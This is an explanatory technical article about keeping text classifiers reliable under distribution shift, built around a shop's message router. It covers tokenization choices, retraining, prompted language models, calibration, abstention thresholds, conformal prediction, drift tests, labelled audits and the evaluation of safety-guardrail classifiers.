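Their main aim was to save tokens without losing much accuracy, so this isn't a 20-point gain over the original model. It does show that adding an entry with a badly chosen starting vector can be worse than not adding it. For the shop, vocabulary expansion would suit product names much better than slang, because the shop knows its product names before its customers do but learns slang from them.

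### Reading bytes

A classifier that reads bytes needs no new vocabulary entries, because every word is already a sequence of known units. But the sequences are longer. "My parcel has not arrived" is five words but 25 bytes, and because a standard transformer compares each position with every other, the number of comparisons grows 25-fold. The number of bytes per character also varies by language. Mehta and colleagues point out that a Chinese character takes three bytes and a Latin letter only one.

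Newer designs shorten the byte sequence inside the model. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes one, the Byte Latent Transformer, which uses a small language model to estimate how predictable the next byte is. It uses these estimates to group bytes into patches of varying length, which the large model then processes. At 8 billion parameters, it performed about as well as models that use ordinary tokens.

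Results on byte-level models differ. According to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), they consistently struggle to match token-based models in training efficiency and later performance. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that a byte-level model with 680 million parameters beat a Llama model more than twice its size, and handled typos and changes in capitalization better. That model groups bytes internally, which may account for some of the disagreement.

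### Reading text as an image

People can read "cl0sed" because it looks like "closed". Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *See the Text*, tried to give a language model the same ability with a method called SeeTok. It draws the text as a picture and cuts the picture into small squares, and the model's visual part turns every four neighbouring squares into one vector. This made English inputs 4.43 times shorter than they were with ordinary tokens, and responses came about a third faster.

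Xing and colleagues compared SeeTok with the same 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL, reading text in the normal way.

| Test | Ordinary tokens | SeeTok |
|---|---|---|
| SST5 (film reviews on a five-step scale) | 28.8% | 44.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 61.9% | 52.5% |

Some of the SST5 gain may come from SeeTok's extra training in following instructions, which the released model in this comparison did not have, rather than from reading images. For the MMLU result, Xing and colleagues suggest that the visual part has had much less exposure to knowledge-heavy text.

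SeeTok's accuracy on MMLU fell less than the ordinary model's when the researchers scrambled letters, replaced them with lookalikes or altered whole words. But it started more than nine points lower, so it is more accurate only when the noise is heavy enough to close that gap. Switching to SeeTok would probably reduce accuracy for a shop whose customers make occasional typos, but it might help a filter catch spam written in lookalike letters.

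### Training on noise

Developers can also add errors to the training text on purpose and keep the labels. Sperduti and Moreo describe a procedure by Namysl and colleagues (2020) that puts a blank before every letter of a word and after the last one, then replaces a few letters or blanks at random, using a table of likely confusions. Finally, it deletes the remaining blanks. For example, "spell" becomes "smpell" if an "m" replaces the blank after the "s", or "spel" if a blank replaces an "l".

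Training on misspellings gives fairly specific protection. In earlier experiments on translation and grammar that Sperduti and Moreo review, models trained on one kind of misspelling still did noticeably worse on other kinds. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) similarly describes training on noise as a way to make a model robust at a chosen scale, such as single characters or whole words. Misspellings also change over time, so the simulated errors used in training may not resemble later real ones.

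Training on noisy text can lower a model's accuracy on clean text. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a byte-level version made from it. Both were trained on noisy versions of questions from HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The token-based model's accuracy on clean questions fell from 73.8% to 71.9%, while the byte-level model still scored 73.6%.

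One test put a space between all characters, as in "p a r c e l". The byte-level model improved from 48.8% to 56.1% on these questions, but the token-based model stayed at 46.6% after ten passes through the noisy data. Training on noise seems to work better when the encoding preserves the information needed to recover the word.

### Continued pre-training

A router needs text from the new source to learn that chat users say "stuff" when they mean a parcel, because noise training doesn't teach this. If the shop has thousands of unlabelled chat messages, its developers can use *continued pre-training*, a form of domain adaptation. They train the router's underlying language model further on the chat messages, using its original task, such as predicting hidden words. Then they fine-tune it on the labelled emails as before.

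Through continued pre-training on unlabeled chats, the model can learn that "where's my stuff" and "my parcel has not arrived" occur in similar conversations. It doesn't learn which team handles them, because the chats have no labels. If chat users mean something different by a familiar phrase, the model may represent the new meaning well after this training, but the router can still send the message to the wrong team.

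XLM-EMO, one of the two emotion classifiers that Piccolo and colleagues tested, is built on a multilingual model that had already been adapted to Twitter in this way. It still lost accuracy when moved from one social-media dataset to another. Piccolo and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on a single dataset improved accuracy on that dataset but distorted features from pre-training and worsened results on other data. A developer who adapts a model to chat therefore needs to test it on the old emails too.

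### Retraining on new labelled text

The most direct way to improve accuracy on new text is to train the classifier on labelled examples of it. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this training on both old and new data. They fine-tuned small Qwen3 language models on four tasks (news topics, film reviews, yes-or-no questions and science questions), then on more of the same data as a control, and finally on three new tasks in turn, with 300 labelled texts for each.

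The table gives accuracy for the model with 0.6 billion parameters. "Plain retraining" simply continues fine-tuning on each new set.

| Test text | Before | After plain retraining | After SHIFT-JEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four original tasks | 78.5% | 76.9% | 77.6% |
| Questions to a bank, 77 kinds | 19.2% | 42.7% | 54.7% |
| Financial tweets, 20 topics | 38.2% | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Requests to a digital assistant, half out of scope | 71.5% | 86.5% | 88.3% |

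The "before" figures come from a different sample of test texts, so differences of a point or two mean little. The gains on new tasks are far larger, and the loss on old tasks is small.

SHIFT-JEV limits forgetting by mixing stored examples from earlier tasks into each round of training. Without these examples, average accuracy fell by 4.8 points. SHIFT-JEV also accepts an update only if the new model does significantly better on 80 held-out texts from the new task and loses no more than five points on earlier tasks.

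That acceptance rule can be too strict. Suppose an update corrects 12 of the 80 labels and spoils six that were right. This is a gain of 7.5 points, but an update that made no real difference would produce a split at least that favourable among 18 changed labels about 12% of the time. SHIFT-JEV's limit is 10%, so it rejects the update. Something like this happened with a larger, 4-billion-parameter model. SHIFT-JEV rejected its update on financial tweets in all three runs and ended at 65.9%, compared with 73.0% for plain retraining.

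One run on the bank questions gives a rough idea of how many labels a developer needs. Accuracy was 18.2% before retraining. SHIFT-JEV rejected an update based on 75 labelled questions, but accuracy rose to 39.8% with 150 and 46.8% with 300, which is only about four examples for each of the 77 kinds of question.

These experiments used correct labels, but the shop's records include deletion requests filed under billing. Someone who knows the categories therefore has to check at least a sample of the new text's labels first.

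### Replacing the classifier with a prompted language model

A prompted model has an advantage when the text changes, because it needs no labelled examples and so isn't fitted to a narrow training set. Piccolo and colleagues compared prompted systems with trained emotion classifiers on ten social-media datasets in five languages. The three best prompted systems were GPT-6 Luna and two decision models, Jev and OpenAI Decisions.

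On average, they scored about one macro F1 point below a classifier trained on the same dataset as the test, and 8 to 15 points above classifiers trained on a different one. Because the test sets were small, the gap with the same-dataset classifier could be as large as four or five points. Results also varied by dataset. Each approach won on some datasets, by up to 22 points, and the trained classifier won clearly on GoEmotions, the largest.

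*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that prompting worked better than fine-tuning on data from another domain, in this case when models graded other models' answers. So a developer who has labels only for the old text has good reason to try a prompted model. However, all ten emotion datasets are public, and the language models may have been trained on some of them.

### Local rules and long lists of labels

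Prompted models do worse when compared with classifiers trained on labels for the task being tested. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) took 24 published papers and replaced each paper's model with Jev. Jev matched or beat the original model, or fell short by no more than half a point, on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only four of the 38 where the original had been trained on the task's own labels.

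The most common reason for falling short was that the annotators followed a rule that the label's name doesn't mention. In one hate-speech dataset, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150. The shop may have rules like this too. If its returns team handles parcels that arrive damaged, a model given only the team names could easily send emails about those parcels to the delivery team.

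Writing the rules into the prompt raised Jev's score by 2.5 points, while a full automatic search for better questions raised it by 14.4. Jev also fell further behind the original model when there were many possible answers, typically reaching 87% of that model's score with up to ten answers but only 61% with a hundred or more.

With 500 labelled examples, Šuppa and Kopčan closed much of the gap. Searching for better questions closed 72% of it in the median case, training an encoder such as RoBERTa closed 59%, and fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, closed 97%. A developer who has labels can therefore combine a large model's broad knowledge with training on local rules.

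### Confidence on unfamiliar tasks

A more accurate classifier may still be confident when it is wrong. Saeed and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen3 model with only a prompt, then after fine-tuning on the four original tasks with a temperature fitted to them. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Test text | Accuracy, prompted | ECE, prompted | Accuracy, fine-tuned | ECE, fine-tuned |
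|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four original tasks | 91.1% | 0.084 | 91.4% | 0.038 |
| Questions to a bank | 55.4% | 0.400 | 56.3% | 0.128 |
| Financial tweets | 60.2% | 0.375 | 59.5% | 0.167 |
| Requests to a digital assistant | 86.8% | 0.119 | 86.2% | 0.066 |

The prompted model got nearly half of the bank questions wrong. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on those questions was about 0.95. Fine-tuning on other tasks barely changed accuracy but removed more than half of the calibration error on the bank questions and the tweets. The remaining error was three to four times as large as on the original tasks.

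On bank questions and tweets, the smallest model was wrong 30% to 60% of the time even in the 5% of answers it was most confident about, so no confidence threshold could have made its answers safe to use.

These models are small, and the best commercial ones are far more accurate. But *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and that newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces part of the problem to training models to follow instructions, after which their calibration is significantly worse.

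*Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) points out that an encoder always returns a valid class, whereas a prompted model that writes its answer can produce text that matches no class. A program can easily detect this failure and send the message to a person. If a developer restricts the output to the listed labels or picks the closest match, the failure can become a silent error.

### What it costs

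*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares trained encoders with two prompted models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test texts came from the same sources as the encoders' training data. Each cell gives macro F1 and the cost of a million requests at January 2026 prices.

| Dataset | Best encoder | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 94.8, $33 | 96.1, $843 | 96.5, $1,175 |
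| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 94.4, $8 | 87.0, $192 | 91.8, $327 |

At the SST-2 prices, labeling the shop's 2,000 messages a day (730,000 a year) would cost about $6 a year with the encoder and about $240 with Claude. Either sum is small compared with the cost of an hour or two of a developer's time each month. A platform that labels a billion posts a day would pay about $8,000 a day for the encoder or $327,000 a day for Claude. Decision models are cheaper to run than these chat models were. Jev's median cost in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests was $0.05 per thousand texts, and OpenAI Decisions matched GPT-6 Luna's quality in about a fifth of the time in the emotion tests.

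A company can also keep its encoder and use a language model only for messages the encoder classifies with low confidence. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) did this with survey answers, sending those with a confidence below 0.5 to the old GPT-3.5. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. But "Please delete my account" would never reach the language model, because the encoder classified it with a confidence of 0.93.

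Relying on a supplier's model also has a less visible drawback, because the model's behaviour can change when the supplier updates it, as Valdes Gonzalez notes. A threshold that the shop chose in March may let through more errors in June, even if the customers' messages haven't changed.

### When the right label is missing

None of these remedies can make a classifier label "Please delete my account" correctly if its only labels are billing, delivery and returns. The classifier picks the best match among its labels, so better vectors or more training can only change which wrong label it picks. If 1% of messages fit no label, no model limited to those labels can exceed 99% accuracy.

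Better encoding can turn a visible mistake into a silent one. Suppose a customer types "Please delete my acount", and the shop uses the simple router that adds up one weight per word. The router skips "acount", and the remaining words give it little evidence, so it picks delivery with a confidence of 0.36. That is below the shop's threshold of 0.6, so the message goes to a person. If a spelling corrector first restores "account", the router wrongly sends the message to billing with a confidence of 0.93, and no person checks it.

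Retraining raised accuracy on Saeed and colleagues' assistant requests partly because the list of labels included "none of the above", so the classifier could learn a correct answer for out-of-scope requests. The shop could add that label, or a specific one for account requests. Either change requires collecting examples and retraining if the router is a trained model, but only a line in the prompt if it is a prompted one. But the developers can only add a label for account requests once somebody has noticed that customers are making them.

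## Abstaining, human review and monitoring

The shop will discover the deletion requests only if some of them reach a person who can see that they fit no team. The router can send messages to people by *abstaining*, or withholding its label when its confidence is too low. But abstention relies on the classifier's own confidence scores, which can be wrong on the same messages it mislabels. Companies therefore also monitor the whole message stream and have people label samples of it.

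### Choosing a threshold

Researchers call a classifier that may abstain a *selective classifier*. Its *coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and its *selective risk* is the error rate on those answers. A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate too. Here are made-up results for 1,000 labelled emails that the shop kept out of training:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate on answers | Upper limit |
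|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 960 | 48 | 96% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| 0.8 | 850 | 17 | 85% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.9 | 700 | 7 | 70% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The last column allows for luck. If e of m answers are wrong, the upper limit b solves

Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = 0.05

where j runs from 0 to e and C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers from m. If the true error rate were b, the shop would see e or fewer mistakes only 5% of the time.

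In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) use this limit to find a threshold for the error rate a developer chooses. Trying several thresholds makes a lucky result more likely, so their procedure divides the 5% by the number of tries. With 1,000 emails it makes ten tries, which raises the limit for a threshold of 0.9 from 1.9% to 2.4%. On a standard set of small photographs, they set a maximum error rate of 1%. The classifier classified 79% of new images from the same set, with an error rate of 0.92% on those images.

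A team with a fixed number of reviewers can instead set the confidence threshold by coverage, the share of emails the classifier handles without review. If the reviewers have time for 10% of emails, the threshold is the 10th percentile of confidence on held-out emails. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes this procedure.

Developers can also train a model to abstain. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), the apparent advantage of training language models this way comes largely from better answers, not from better decisions about when to abstain.

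### When the messages change

The guarantee holds only if new messages come from the same distribution as the held-out emails. Suppose that for every 1,000 ordinary messages, the shop now also gets 20 requests to delete an account, and the classifier labels each one incorrectly with a confidence of 0.93. All 20 pass the threshold of 0.9, so the number of wrong answers rises from 7 of 700 to 27 of 720, or 3.75%, which is above the limit of 2.4%. Coverage barely changes, from 70% to 70.6%, so a manager who watches only coverage would not notice the problem.

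*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also reports that abstention became worse at separating easy inputs from hard ones as the data shifted further. This happened both on artificial data and on cancer images from a hospital system that was not in the training data.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels instead of one. The shop could build such sets from 999 held-out emails:

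1. For each email, compute 1 minus the probability that the router gave the correct label.
2. Sort the 999 results and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off. (For n emails and a target of 90%, the position is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.)
3. For a new message, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.6, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.4. The parcel message gets {delivery}. "You billed me twice for the parcel I returned" might get {billing, returns}, and the shop could send any message with more than one label to a person. In the long run, at least 90% of sets contain the right label if new messages and held-out emails are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Papers on conformal prediction call this share coverage, a term also used for the share of messages answered.

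The 90% guarantee applies to all messages together. If half of them get a single label and every failure falls in that half, 20% of the automatic labels are wrong even though the guarantee holds. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a method can reach 90% by covering familiar inputs and systematically failing on unfamiliar ones. For example, "Please delete my account" gets {billing}, which is wrong but looks certain because it contains only one label.

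Conformal prediction's guarantee about how often its prediction sets contain the right answer does not hold after a distribution shift. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that it failed when the images changed, and also when the images stayed the same but some diagnoses became more common. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) is a case study on tabular data from the COVID-19 period. In validation, 84% to nearly 100% of sets contained the right answer. After the shift, 12% to 100% did, depending on the task.

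### Guarantees tested on shifted text

Saeed and colleagues compared abstention rules on their two fine-tuned Qwen3 models, with a target error rate of at most 10% among the answers given. They set the thresholds using familiar data and two additional datasets, then tested each model 27 times, three times on each of nine kinds of shifted data. The learned score in the table comes from a small model that predicts errors using the confidence, the gap between the top two options, the number of options and how evenly the probabilities are spread.

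| Model and rule | Answered | Error rate on answers | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, confidence | 43% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| 0.6 billion, learned score | 38% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| 0.6 billion, conformal sets with one label | 54% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 |
| 4 billion, confidence | 56% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| 4 billion, learned score | 56% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| 4 billion, conformal sets with one label | 74% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |

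Confidence and the learned score ranked each model's answers by risk in nearly the same order. The learned score did better mainly because its threshold still worked on tasks with more or fewer options, while a confidence of 0.9 means something different with four options than with 77. The comparison puts the conformal sets at a disadvantage because their guarantee doesn't cover the error rate on single-label answers, but a company that automates those answers would still get these errors.

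None of the rules worked well when the researchers removed the correct option, leaving only wrong answers. The confidence rule abstained on only about 35% of these questions with either model. With the larger model, the rule based on the learned score abstained on 17%.

A stricter target doesn't solve this. With a 5% target and thresholds set on familiar data alone, usually no threshold passed the procedure, so the system abstained on every input. That avoided silent errors but left everything unclassified.

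### Reviewing 100,000 messages a day

Suppose a large company gets 100,000 messages a day and 1% of them are OOD. Its detector accepts 95% of ID messages and has an FPR95 of 20%, which is better than most detectors have on new kinds of request. It flags 4,950 of the 99,000 ID messages and 800 of the 1,000 OOD ones. Only 14% of the 5,750 flagged messages are OOD, and 200 OOD messages go unflagged.

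At 30 seconds each, the flagged messages take about 48 hours of reading a day, of which 41 go to ordinary messages. The table shows how the mix changes when OOD messages are rarer or more common:

| OOD share of messages | ID flagged | OOD flagged | Share of flags that are OOD | OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,995 | 80 | 1.6% | 20 |
| 1% | 4,950 | 800 | 14% | 200 |
| 10% | 4,500 | 8,000 | 64% | 2,000 |

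A reviewer at the company sees about six ordinary messages for every unusual one, and would see 62 if the OOD share were 0.1%. People who keep finding nothing wrong may start approving messages without reading them properly. *RE-AD* (2026) describes a tool that flagged possible mistakes to people labelling data. Over a month, they accepted and fixed 82% of the flagged errors. Even at that rate, the developers presented the flags as optional suggestions to avoid alert fatigue. The 82% may partly reflect people getting used to the tool and changes to its interface.

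Reviewers also need a way to record that no label fits. If their screen offers only billing, delivery and returns, they will label a deletion request as billing even when it has been correctly flagged for review.

The company also gets silent errors from ordinary messages, probably more than the 200 from accepted OOD messages. If the classifier mislabels 2% of the ordinary messages that pass, it adds 1,881 wrong labels a day.

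### Signals from the whole stream

Checking messages individually makes it possible to stop any that fail. Comparing many messages with earlier ones can reveal a gradual change in the stream even when each message passes its own check, but it usually doesn't show which messages caused the change.

| Signal | Can reveal | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-token rate | New scripts and symbols, and new words if the vocabulary holds whole words | Typos split into word pieces, new requests in known words |
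| Tokens per word | Typos, new names, other languages | New requests in known words, old words with new meanings |
| Share of each predicted label | Growth in one kind of message, a surge of new requests that all go to one team | Rare new requests, changes that cancel out |
| Average confidence | Text that doesn't clearly fit one label | Confident errors, changes in how common each label is |

Some evidence suggests that the vocabulary signals track performance. *TokEval* (2026) found that, within a language, text that needed more tokens per word was harder for language models to predict. Languages differ in their usual number of tokens per word, so a company should compare Hindi messages with earlier Hindi messages, not with English ones. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) compared three text datasets over time. Classifiers held up best on book reviews, whose vocabulary was shrinking, while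 the vocabulary of the two social-media datasets grew.

New words don't always cause errors, though. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) measures changes in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning separately. "The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic" differ greatly in vocabulary but are close in meaning, so a mood classifier should give them the same label.

Saeed and colleagues tested three of these kinds of signal on simulated streams of 200 familiar texts followed by 200 shifted ones. The table shows how often an alarm went off with the larger model.

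| Signal | Other tasks | Assistant requests, half out of scope | Changed label shares | False alarms with no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 97% | 94% | 0% | 5% |
| Distance from familiar texts | 98% | 98% | 0% | 5% |
| Shares of predicted labels | 94% | 98% | 99% | 10% |

A change in label shares showed up only in the predicted labels, because each text still looked familiar and the classifier gave it the usual confidence. Such a label shift may be harmless, and it barely reduced accuracy in these tests.

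The high detection rates for assistant requests are weak evidence about detection of deletion requests, because the familiar texts were news, film reviews and quiz questions. When only half of the later texts were shifted, monitoring confidence triggered an alarm in 34% of these streams instead of 94%.

### Comparing two time windows

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of messages, such as last month's and this week's, could plausibly come from the same distribution. Much of the work on drift alarms builds on Rabanser and colleagues, who compared ways of running such tests on a classifier's inputs and outputs.

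For a number such as confidence, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Here F(z) is the share of messages with a value of at most z. If 30% of last month's messages had a confidence of at most 0.8 and 42% of this week's do, the gap at that point is 0.12. For predicted labels they used the chi-squared test,

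X² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

where the expected counts assume that nothing has changed. Suppose the shop compares two windows of 1,000 messages:

| | Billing | Delivery | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old window | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| New window | 350 | 470 | 180 |
| Expected in each | 325 | 485 | 190 |

X² is 5.83, just below the 5.99 needed for an alarm at the 5% level. With 2,000 messages per window and the same shares, X² would double and trigger the alarm.

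A rare new type of request is much harder to find this way. If deletion requests make up 1% of messages and all go to billing, billing's share rises from 30% to 30.7%. The shop would need about 50,000 messages in each window, nearly a month's worth, for the test to be likely to detect that rise.

Rabanser and colleagues found the same weakness with images. With 1,000 new images, tests on the classifier's probabilities detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one image in ten. With 100 images, the figures were 64% and 25%. Testing the classifier's probabilities worked better than testing only its predicted labels.

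They also tried to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They trained a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, then checked the original classifier's labels on the inputs that the second most confidently classified as new. This requires correct labels for only a small fraction of the inputs. An alarm alone doesn't show that a shift is harmful. In the COVID-19 study, drift tests went off for every task, including those whose conformal sets still worked.

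### False alarms

A shop that tests four independent signals every day at the 5% level will get at least one false alarm on about 68 days a year. A *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, cuts this to about 18 days but makes real changes harder to detect.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a table of census data in which nothing changed. One of the detectors was the population stability index (PSI), which is widely used in industry:

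PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

PSI is summed over ten ranges of a variable, and the usual alarm level is 0.2. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on almost none with 250 or more. Small daily samples trigger alarms because chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.18 when 50 records are spread over ten ranges.

Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms from the other tests, but the detailed results list identical figures with and without it, both close to zero. The result for PSI is clear, although it comes from tabular data, so the cut-off of 200 records would need checking before being used for text.

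There is little evidence from systems in use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review that includes the websites of monitoring tools, found 45 claims of use in production with no evaluation, the most common form of evidence. It found only six evaluations in production from industry and three from universities.

An alarm is also useless if nobody knows how to respond. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, recommend deciding before launch what happens immediately after an alarm, how staff will assess the impact and how they will fix the cause. At the shop, someone could read 50 recent billing messages on the day of the alarm, then decide whether to add a label or retrain the router.

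### Labelled audits

Silent errors cannot, in general, be measured from unlabelled messages. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that accuracy on new data cannot be determined from old labelled data and new unlabelled data without assumptions about the kind of shift. Some changes, such as moving refund questions to another team, change the correct label without changing the messages.

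The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the messages that the classifier answered, including those with very high confidence. In the example with 100,000 messages, the detector accepts 94,250 a day, of which 2,081 (2.2%) get wrong labels. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 22 errors, so it would estimate the error rate to within about plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. Only about two of the 22 errors would be OOD messages, and there is a 12% chance that the sample would contain none. An audit of this size therefore measures the overall error rate fairly well but can easily miss a new kind of request on any one day.

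Auditors can get more from the same effort by checking suspicious messages more often, as long as they know each message's chance of selection. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) develops estimates of this type. Suppose the company checks 500 of the 10,000 most unusual accepted messages and 500 of the other 84,250. Each checked message stands for 20 messages in the unusual group and for 168.5 in the other. If auditors find 30 errors among the unusual messages and eight among the rest, the estimate is

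30 × 20 + 8 × 168.5 = 1,948 errors, or 2.1%

Simply dividing 38 errors by 1,000 would give 3.8%, which is far too high. Every message also needs some chance of selection.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) used this kind of sampling to estimate how common rule-breaking posts are on a platform. For the same number of labels, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn only by how often people saw each post. Labelling with a language model cut the cost per label by about 95%. This is a risk in audits of silent errors, because the language model may make the same mistakes as the classifier. Saeed and colleagues cite research in which decision models and language-model judges made mistakes on the same items, so people should label at least part of the sample.

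Separate estimates for each class require more labeled examples. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) calculates how many are needed to check conformal sets class by class after a shift. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many.

### CorrectGuard

Privacy rules sometimes forbid staff to read customers' messages, which rules out an ordinary audit. To try to estimate errors without one, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman at Microsoft (*CorrectGuard*, 2026) trained a separate model to predict whether a *guardrail*, a classifier that flags harmful or manipulative text, had made the right decision. The separate model takes the text and the guardrail's decision as input and has no access to the guardrail's internals.

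One study used 13 public datasets of harmful requests, attacks on chatbots and harmless text. In each round, training used 12 of the datasets and testing used the one left out. This imitates the situation of a company that has labels for old kinds of text but none for what its customers now send.

The baseline is to assume that the guardrail is always right, so its accuracy equals the guardrail's. The table shows how much two versions of the separate model improved on this baseline. One is a small network that takes an embedding of the text as input, and the other is GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt.

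| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | Gain, small network | Errors caught | Gain, GPT-5.4 | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.58 | 0.144 | 49% | 0.258 | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.68 | 0.030 | 36% | 0.085 | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 0.69 | 0.012 | 29% | 0.125 | 67% |

The small network helped the weakest guardrail a lot but barely helped the strongest. GPT-5.4 helped all three guardrails but still missed at least a quarter of the errors.

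Part of the gain comes from the fact that a guardrail has only two possible answers, so a model that predicts the guardrail is wrong is also predicting the other answer. GPT-5.4's results therefore mean that it would have been a more accurate guardrail itself, and a company that can afford to run it on every message could use its answers instead.

A company can also use the separate models to choose which decisions to accept automatically. With the best ranking for each guardrail, it could accept 24% to 36% of decisions at an error rate of 10%, or 38% to 52% at 15%. These figures come from the curves for the test data, and a company running a live service without labels wouldn't know where to set the threshold. The predicted probabilities are little help with that, since even the best-calibrated version had an expected calibration error of 0.206. Faulkner and colleagues recommend the method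 for ranking decisions but not for estimating a guardrail's overall accuracy.

### Resetting thresholds after a model update

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how updating a language model affects guardrails that read its internal vectors. They set each guardrail's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the guardrail or its threshold.

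In 10 of 18 tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. At a company with 100,000 harmless messages a day, that would raise the number of daily false alarms from about 1,000 to about 15,000.

AUROC barely reflected the problem, changing by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests. Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, but it can greatly increase the share of harmless prompts flagged. If their scores were normally distributed, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations would raise that share from 1% to 15% with a fixed threshold.

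The developer can repair this by running a saved set of harmless prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold until it flags 1% of them again. In the nine tests of the study's first phase, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. The repair needs no new labels, but it restores only that rate. To find out how many harmful prompts the guardrail still catches, the developer also has to run labelled harmful prompts through it.
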